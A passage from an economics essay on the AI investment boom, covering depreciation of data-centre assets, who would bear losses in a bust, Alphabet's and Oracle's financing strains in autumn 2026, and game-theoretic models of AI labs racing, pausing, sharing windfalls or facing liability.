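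Spillovers from only part of AI's output could be enough to justify what looks like overinvestment. Investment at 1.5 times the efficient level, as in Rungcharoenkitkul's baseline, would be exactly right if AI's output were worth 31% more to society than the baseline assumes. Suppose some of the output benefits other people by as much as its full private value, in line with Bloom and colleagues' lower figure, and the rest has no spillovers. Just under a third of the output would then need to have spillovers to justify that investment. Investment at three times the efficient level would require slightly larger spillovers, and on all the output.

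### What would be left after a bust?

A railway built in 1847 could carry passengers for generations, whoever owned it. Fibre also lasts for decades, and its owner can raise its capacity by replacing the electronics at each end. Most AI spending goes on equipment that won't last nearly as long.

The table tracks $100 billion of spending, split into $65 billion for equipment and $35 billion for buildings, as in Alphabet's accounts of its technical infrastructure. It assumes that each loses value evenly over its life and that buildings last 20 years.

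| Value remaining | Equipment lasts six years | Equipment lasts three years |
|---|---|---|
| After two years | $75bn | $53bn |
| After five years | $37bn | $26bn |
| After ten years | $18bn | $18bn |

The timing of a bust therefore matters much more for AI than it did for railways. If the bust came after the chips were old, companies would have little left to sell except their buildings and power connections. Those might still be valuable, particularly while electricity is scarce, but a data centre far from other users of power is worth little if nobody wants a data centre there.

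Knowledge lasts longest, because other companies can keep using a better training method after its inventor has failed, but only if they have learned how it works. If a bankrupt lab's creditors sold its research to one competitor that kept it secret, the public would gain much less than it did from unused fibre.

### Who would bear the losses?

Part of an investor's loss is a transfer to the later buyer and its customers. If lenders take over a $10 billion data centre and sell it for $3 billion, they and the shareholders together lose $7 billion, but the buyer can charge customers far less and still make a profit. The sale uses up no more labour or materials, because those went into the building years earlier.

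A recession is different, because the income lost does not go to anyone else. The BIS finds that the canal and railway manias, the boom of the 1920s and the dotcom boom all ended in recessions. Quinn sees less harm in the railway bust, telling Harford that a bust has limited effects when banks have stayed out of the boom, as they did in the 1840s. Individual investors, including Charles Darwin and the Brontë sisters, provided almost all of the money for the railways.

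Losses on AI investment would spread further. Funds that lend directly to companies have quadrupled their lending to AI and information technology in five years, to about 15% of their portfolios, and banks have lent to such funds. If those funds stopped lending, small companies unrelated to AI could lose credit. Axios adds that engineering firms and data centre developers have borrowed to expand, and could struggle to repay if the hyperscalers cut back.

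People saving for a pension would lose money too, even if they had never chosen to invest in AI. American shares make up about 64% of a leading index of global shares, so someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks it would lose $12,800 if American shares fell by 20% and the rest held steady. Cheap AI might be useful enough in daily life to make up for some savers' losses, but a retired person who seldom uses it would get little to offset theirs.

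A recession that cut one year's American output by 2% would destroy about $630 billion of income. At a discount rate of 10%, users would have to gain about $145 billion a year for six years to offset the loss. If the benefits lasted 20 years, $74 billion a year would be enough. So even a mild recession could cancel the public's gain from cheap chips, but would be less likely to cancel the gain from lasting knowledge.

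### When investors lose and society gains

The conditions fit in one line. Let C be what a project costs and R the revenue it brings in. Let S be the benefit to everyone else beyond what they pay, T the profit lost by rivals, and L the damage a bust does to the wider economy, all in present value. Investors lose and society gains if

R < C < R + S − T − L.

Suppose a project costs $100 billion and earns $70 billion, so its investors lose $30 billion. Other people gain $60 billion and rivals lose $10 billion. If the bust does $5 billion of wider damage, society gains $15 billion overall. If it does $25 billion of damage, society loses $5 billion, although the project and its users are the same.

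S is larger when the assets outlast their first owner and are cheap enough for a new owner to keep running, and when competition makes owners pass the savings on to customers. T is smaller when a project offers something new. L is smaller when the losses fall on shareholders who can afford them. The fibre boom did well on S, and Meta's shareholders could absorb a bad investment more safely than a heavily indebted developer could.

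The comparisons above are between building and not building, but it is more useful to compare the AI boom with a slower one, which might have produced much the same research with fewer duplicated chips and less debt. Defenders of bubbles argue that nobody would take the risk of building without one, because competitors copy successful ideas and customers get most of the benefit. That may have been true of some railways, but the large technology companies would have built many data centres without a mania.

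## What would make the companies spend less?

A company that fears falling behind might still spend less if it ran short of money, if its rivals slowed down too, or if winning became less valuable. In the autumn of 2026, investors began to question how much more money to supply.

### When the cash runs short

Alphabet's operating cash flow was $42.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $169 billion a year at that rate. Wheatley (2026), in *Alphabet's stock sinks after shocking investors with top-and-bottom line miss*, reports that the company expects capital expenditure of more than $300 billion in 2027. Even if its operating cash flow grew by a quarter, Alphabet would need about $90 billion from other sources. Its long-term debt had already risen from $21.6 billion to $125.1 billion in a year.

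Alphabet can probably afford to borrow that much. At 5% interest, another $90 billion of debt would cost $4.5 billion a year, and Alphabet's operating profit was $40.6 billion in the third quarter alone. Weaker companies will reach their borrowing limit much sooner. Oracle's capex was $55.7 billion in its 2026 financial year. It raised $43 billion of debt and $5 billion from shares that year, according to Gibson (2026), in *Big Tech debt-driven AI race tests investor confidence*.

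Higher borrowing costs have little effect on whether a data centre is worth building. To earn a 10% return, $600 billion of AI purchases would need about $175 billion of revenue a year if the equipment lasted six years. To earn 15%, they would need about $197 billion, an eighth more, because most of the money goes on equipment that soon needs replacing. The same increase in the rate of return would raise the yearly capital cost of a 40-year power station by almost half. Lenders would therefore reduce spending on AI much more by refusing to lend than by charging more.

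Shareholders can't easily overrule someone with Zuckerberg's voting control. But after a 13% fall in its share price, a company has to issue 15% more shares to raise the same amount. It can still protect its AI budget by cutting dividends, share buybacks or staff first.

If money became scarce for every company at once, they could all be better off. In the Tullock contest for $4 trillion, four firms each spend $0.75 trillion and expect to gain $0.25 trillion. If investors gave each firm no more than $0.5 trillion, each would still have a one-in-four chance of winning, and its expected gain would double to $0.5 trillion. Funds that own shares in all four firms have a reason to want such a limit, because they gain nothing when one firm takes customers from another.

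### Autumn 2026

In July, Alphabet reported free cash flow of minus $5.9 billion for the second quarter, its first negative figure in at least a decade. It still raised its capital spending forecast, and its shares fell (The News International's *Alphabet shares fall as AI spending forecast climbs to $205bn* (2026)). Free cash flow fell further in the third quarter, to minus $9.1 billion. On 29 October the shares fell almost 13%, cutting Alphabet's market value by more than $500 billion (EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026)).

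Investors that week may have cared more about what companies' spending was earning than how large it was. Microsoft's shares rose by almost 3% in late trading after it reported $39.4 billion of cash capex, when analysts had expected $45.9 billion, according to *Alphabet盘后跌超9%* (罗, 2026). Restraint alone doesn't seem to explain the rise, because Alphabet had also spent less than analysts expected. Microsoft's cloud growth had sped up, while Alphabet's revenue disappointed analysts. *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper* (Lang and Uberti, 2026) reports that growth in search advertising had slowed partly because of Google's own AI search.

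Oracle's shares rose 10.7% on 28 October after it promised to raise no more than $20 billion of new financing through its 2030 financial year (Dina (2026), in *Oracle shares jump as it targets $30B in free cash flow*). But the limit excluded refinanced debt and $20 billion of shares that Oracle had already sold (财联社 (2026), in *甲骨文，大涨10%*). Oracle had also previously announced the $20 billion of new financing, as the remainder of that year's funding. It still planned to add 7 gigawatts of data centres, and expected its capex to peak in the 2027 and 2028 financial years.

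On 5 November, chip shares fell by as much as 11.2%, and the cost of insuring the debt of CoreWeave, a neocloud, against default reached a record. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reports that investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI and construction delays. Oreskovic's *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (2026) says that voters had overwhelmingly rejected data centres on 3 November. Analysts at UBS estimated that construction pauses could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity that the United States was due to add in 2028.

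When investors sell because they fear a company won't be able to build, they aren't asking it to build less. Technology shares had also slipped in September when AI executives called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026). A pause in construction would at least hold back rivals at the same time, so none would fall behind by complying. But the threat of a pause could make companies rush to secure sites that already have permission.

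None of the big companies responded to Alphabet's bad quarter by cutting its spending plans. Alphabet kept its forecast of $195–205 billion for 2026, and Microsoft's $5 billion reduction came from late deliveries. After the November sell-off, Oracle said on the 23rd that it had raised all the money it needed for its contract with OpenAI and that its next large campus was on track. Its funding included credit from suppliers, which lets a company issue fewer bonds and shares without spending less. Companies usually revise their budgets when they report results, so the sell-off may not affect spending plans until early 2027.

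### If a weaker rival drops out

If money does run short, some companies will have to leave the race before others. That should reduce total spending, but the survivors might each spend more. When one of the four firms leaves the Tullock contest, total spending falls from $3 trillion to $2.67 trillion, while each survivor's spending rises from $0.75 trillion to $0.89 trillion. In Lee and Wilde's patent race, where firms pay until someone wins, each survivor spends at a slower rate instead.

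It also matters which company leaves the race. The leader can spend less if its only close rival gives up, but two companies tied for the lead have little reason to cut their spending when a distant follower gives up.

If OpenAI failed, some spending could fall and some could rise. Oracle would lose its largest order, and other cloud companies might build less. But Anthropic would gain many of OpenAI's customers and could rent the chips OpenAI no longer needed.

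### Stopping together

In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development to let safety research catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported the idea. Two models help explain when companies could slow down without a government forcing them.

In the shared-disaster model of *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that each of two firms improves its technology at a steady pace until it stops for good. The risk of disaster depends on how advanced the leader's technology is, and disappears once both firms have stopped.

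Suppose progress raises a firm's profit by 20% a year, half by making the technology more useful and half by taking customers from its rival. The danger starts at 5% a year and doubles every year, so it reaches 20% after two years. From then on, a firm would rather stop even if its rival made no further progress. If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the first to stop knows that the other will follow, so neither goes beyond two years.

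Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that at least one firm will continue for about 1.9 years. The firms would do best together by stopping after one year, when the danger reaches the 10% that progress adds to their combined profit. Business stealing accounts for the remaining 0.9 years or so. The race is therefore limited when firms can see each other stop, but it can still last well beyond the point they would choose together.

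If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the rival loses more by stopping first. With a long enough delay, both firms may race until disaster. Fudenberg and Koh's charts use a discount rate of 10%, a gain of 50% from a firm's own progress, a loss of 25% from its rival's and a hazard rate of 100%. If these are yearly rates, the firms race until disaster only if the average delay is more than 15 years. At a hazard rate of 60%, the delay must be more than seven years. Slow detection alone therefore looks like a modest obstacle to stopping for firms that trust each other.

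Distrust is more dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that fear their rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. Suppose news of a stop takes two years on average to arrive:

- If a firm sees less than a 9% chance that its rival is rational, both firms race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, they may either race or stop together.
- Above 17%, the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust grows.

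These percentages are low because the danger is extreme. If the hazard rate is 60% instead of 100%, endless racing is ruled out only if a firm believes there is at least a 38% chance that its rival is rational.

Faster detection can make things worse over a middle range of delays, because each firm is tempted to carry on until it has seen the other stop. If each firm sees about an 8% chance that the other is rational, they can stop together when the average detection delay is more than about 2.3 years, but not when it is between seven months and 2.3 years. When the delay is under seven months, one firm can stop first and expect a rational rival to follow.

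*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a later model in which firms can pause and start again, and the danger depends on how far the leader is ahead of safety research. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, only pacing is stable when it is high, and either can happen in between. Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. Hidden progress makes it harder, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival can respond.

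These results carry over only partly to capital spending. Firms in the models stop because they share the danger, and a glut of data centres is a much milder threat. If Microsoft stopped building, Google might serve Microsoft's customers. Data centres are far easier to see than research, though, so companies could check one another's construction more reliably than their progress towards AGI. Even a successful pause in research might not reduce capital spending much, because a lab could use the same chips to serve customers.

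### What may rivals agree?

Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree to spend less. American law forbids competitors to agree to fix prices or limit output, and courts generally won't consider justifications for doing so. An agreement between Amazon, Google and Microsoft to build fewer data centres would look very much like a limit on output, because customers would pay more for scarcer capacity. European Union law expressly prohibits agreements to limit investment or technical development, although companies can defend an agreement that benefits customers enough.

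Safety standards are easier to justify under antitrust law. Gan cites Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to qualifying joint ventures and standard-setting, under which a court weighs the benefits against the harm to competition. An agreement to test models before release could pass. An agreement to slow research is harder to classify, because it delays better products along with the dangers. A joint venture to build one data centre instead of two could also avoid duplication, as long as it didn't become a way to restrict supply.

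Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September 2026, Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) committed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, has no penalties and doesn't limit speed. Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before, and notes that even the companies' regular meetings about standards may raise competition concerns.

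American companies can lawfully slow down on their own, or lobby together for a law that binds them all. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, dean of the University of Chicago's public policy school, told UChicago Harris (2026) that a company may want such a law for selfish reasons, since limits on every company relieve it of the pressure to keep up. Critics worry that rules written with the leading companies' help would mainly protect those companies from new competitors.

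### How much could a smaller prize slow the labs?

Gan estimates how much the competition speeds up research. Gan models three labs from the point where AI can automate machine-learning engineering to the point where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to research. Moving faster improves its odds of winning a commercial prize but raises the chance of a catastrophe that would leave every lab with nothing.

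The table gives Gan's results, with a few of the times worked out from Gan's formula.

| Situation | Share of computing used for research | Months to complete | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Four labs race | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| The prize shrinks by two-thirds | 8.4% | 29 | 49% |
| Each lab counts all the danger from its own research | 3.1% | 37 | 33% |
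| Speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% | 35% (the other two) | 20 (the other two) | 57% |
| A common rule delays the labs by at most a year | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| A common rule with no such limit | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

The first row is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then chose the effect of speed on the odds so that labs would spend half their computing power on research. The other rows depend on that choice, so they are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

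Removing the contest closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. But if each lab already counted all the danger from its own research, removing the contest would close only another 39% of the gap. The contest and the uncounted danger strengthen each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the gap between them. Gan averages the two figures to get 65%, which falls to 44% if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead of 75%.

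In every row, the labs' computing power doubles every six months whatever they decide. Gan's results therefore show how labs would use their chips, but not how many fewer they would buy.

### Sharing the winner's profits

A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profit. Such promises would make winning worth less to the companies, so they should spend less on trying to win.

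The details matter a great deal. Suppose the four firms competing for $4 trillion all promise half of the winner's gains to the public:

| What the winner shares | Total spending |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $3.0tn |
| Half of the prize | $1.5tn |
| Half of the prize after subtracting its own spending | $1.9tn |
| Half of its profit, while the fund repays half of each loser's loss | $3.0tn |

In the last case, the promise has no effect because it halves the cost of competing as well as the reward. A clause written like an ordinary tax on profit could therefore restrain the race much less than its supporters hope.

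Every company also has to make the promise. If only one of the four promised away half the prize, winning would be worth $2 trillion to it, less than the $2.67 trillion that the other three would spend without it. It should then drop out, which would cut total spending by only 11% and make the companies that didn't sign more likely to win.

A company can easily promise to share a windfall while the windfall seems remote, but if it owned AGI, it might be powerful enough to break the promise. Such a promise would also do little to slow a lab that wants to be first for moral reasons or a company protecting an existing business.

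### Open access

If every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead. In Gan's model, labs then slow to the same pace as under the common rule. They also take into account all the danger their research creates, because each discovery moves every lab forward.

Short delays in publishing would restore some of the competition. By Gan's formula, a three-month lead raises a lab's chance of beating two otherwise equal rivals from 33% to 38.5%. Labs could also keep their best research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the others published. Openness would also give powerful methods to people who would misuse them.

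Even if every company had the same models, capital spending might not fall much, because companies could still compete to run them more cheaply or serve more customers. Meta gives away some of its models and still plans to spend at least $135 billion in 2026.

### Liability

Liability could give a company a reason to wait, because only the company responsible for the harm would pay for it. In Tan's model, fear of a catastrophe that would hurt both firms equally doesn't stop either from trying to be first.

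Gan's table gives a rough idea of how strong the effect could be. When each lab counts all the danger its research creates for the labs, research falls from 50% of computing power to 3.1%. Liability for harm to the public would add to this effect.

Liability can't make a company pay for a catastrophe that destroys it, and even a smaller disaster could cost more than the company owns. Compulsory insurance would help with losses that insurers could afford. Liability is also aimed at dangerous research and products, so a company might respond by testing its models more carefully without building fewer data centres.

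### Fewer rivals

Competition can make a dangerous race worse, even though it usually benefits customers. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives.

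When there are more than a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to make them worse off. Wioletta Dziuda told UChicago Harris that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. More resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner. Above the critical number they also make it more dangerous, but below it they can make it safer because firms spend some of them on safety, so limits on computing power could backfire. Dziuda suggests reducing the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public project could encourage private firms to slow down.

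In Gan's main results, reducing the number of labs from three to two also slows the race sharply. But if each lab adds a fixed danger of its own, the pressure to compete is highest with three labs, so going from four to three could make each lab race harder.

A government that limited the number of labs would have to choose which ones could stay. The remaining labs could charge more and might gain enough political influence to weaken the rules, and there would be fewer independent attempts to find a safer method. Even two well-funded labs could spend heavily if neither was ahead and each thought the other was about to win. If the limit applied only in the United States, Chinese labs would still compete with those that remained.
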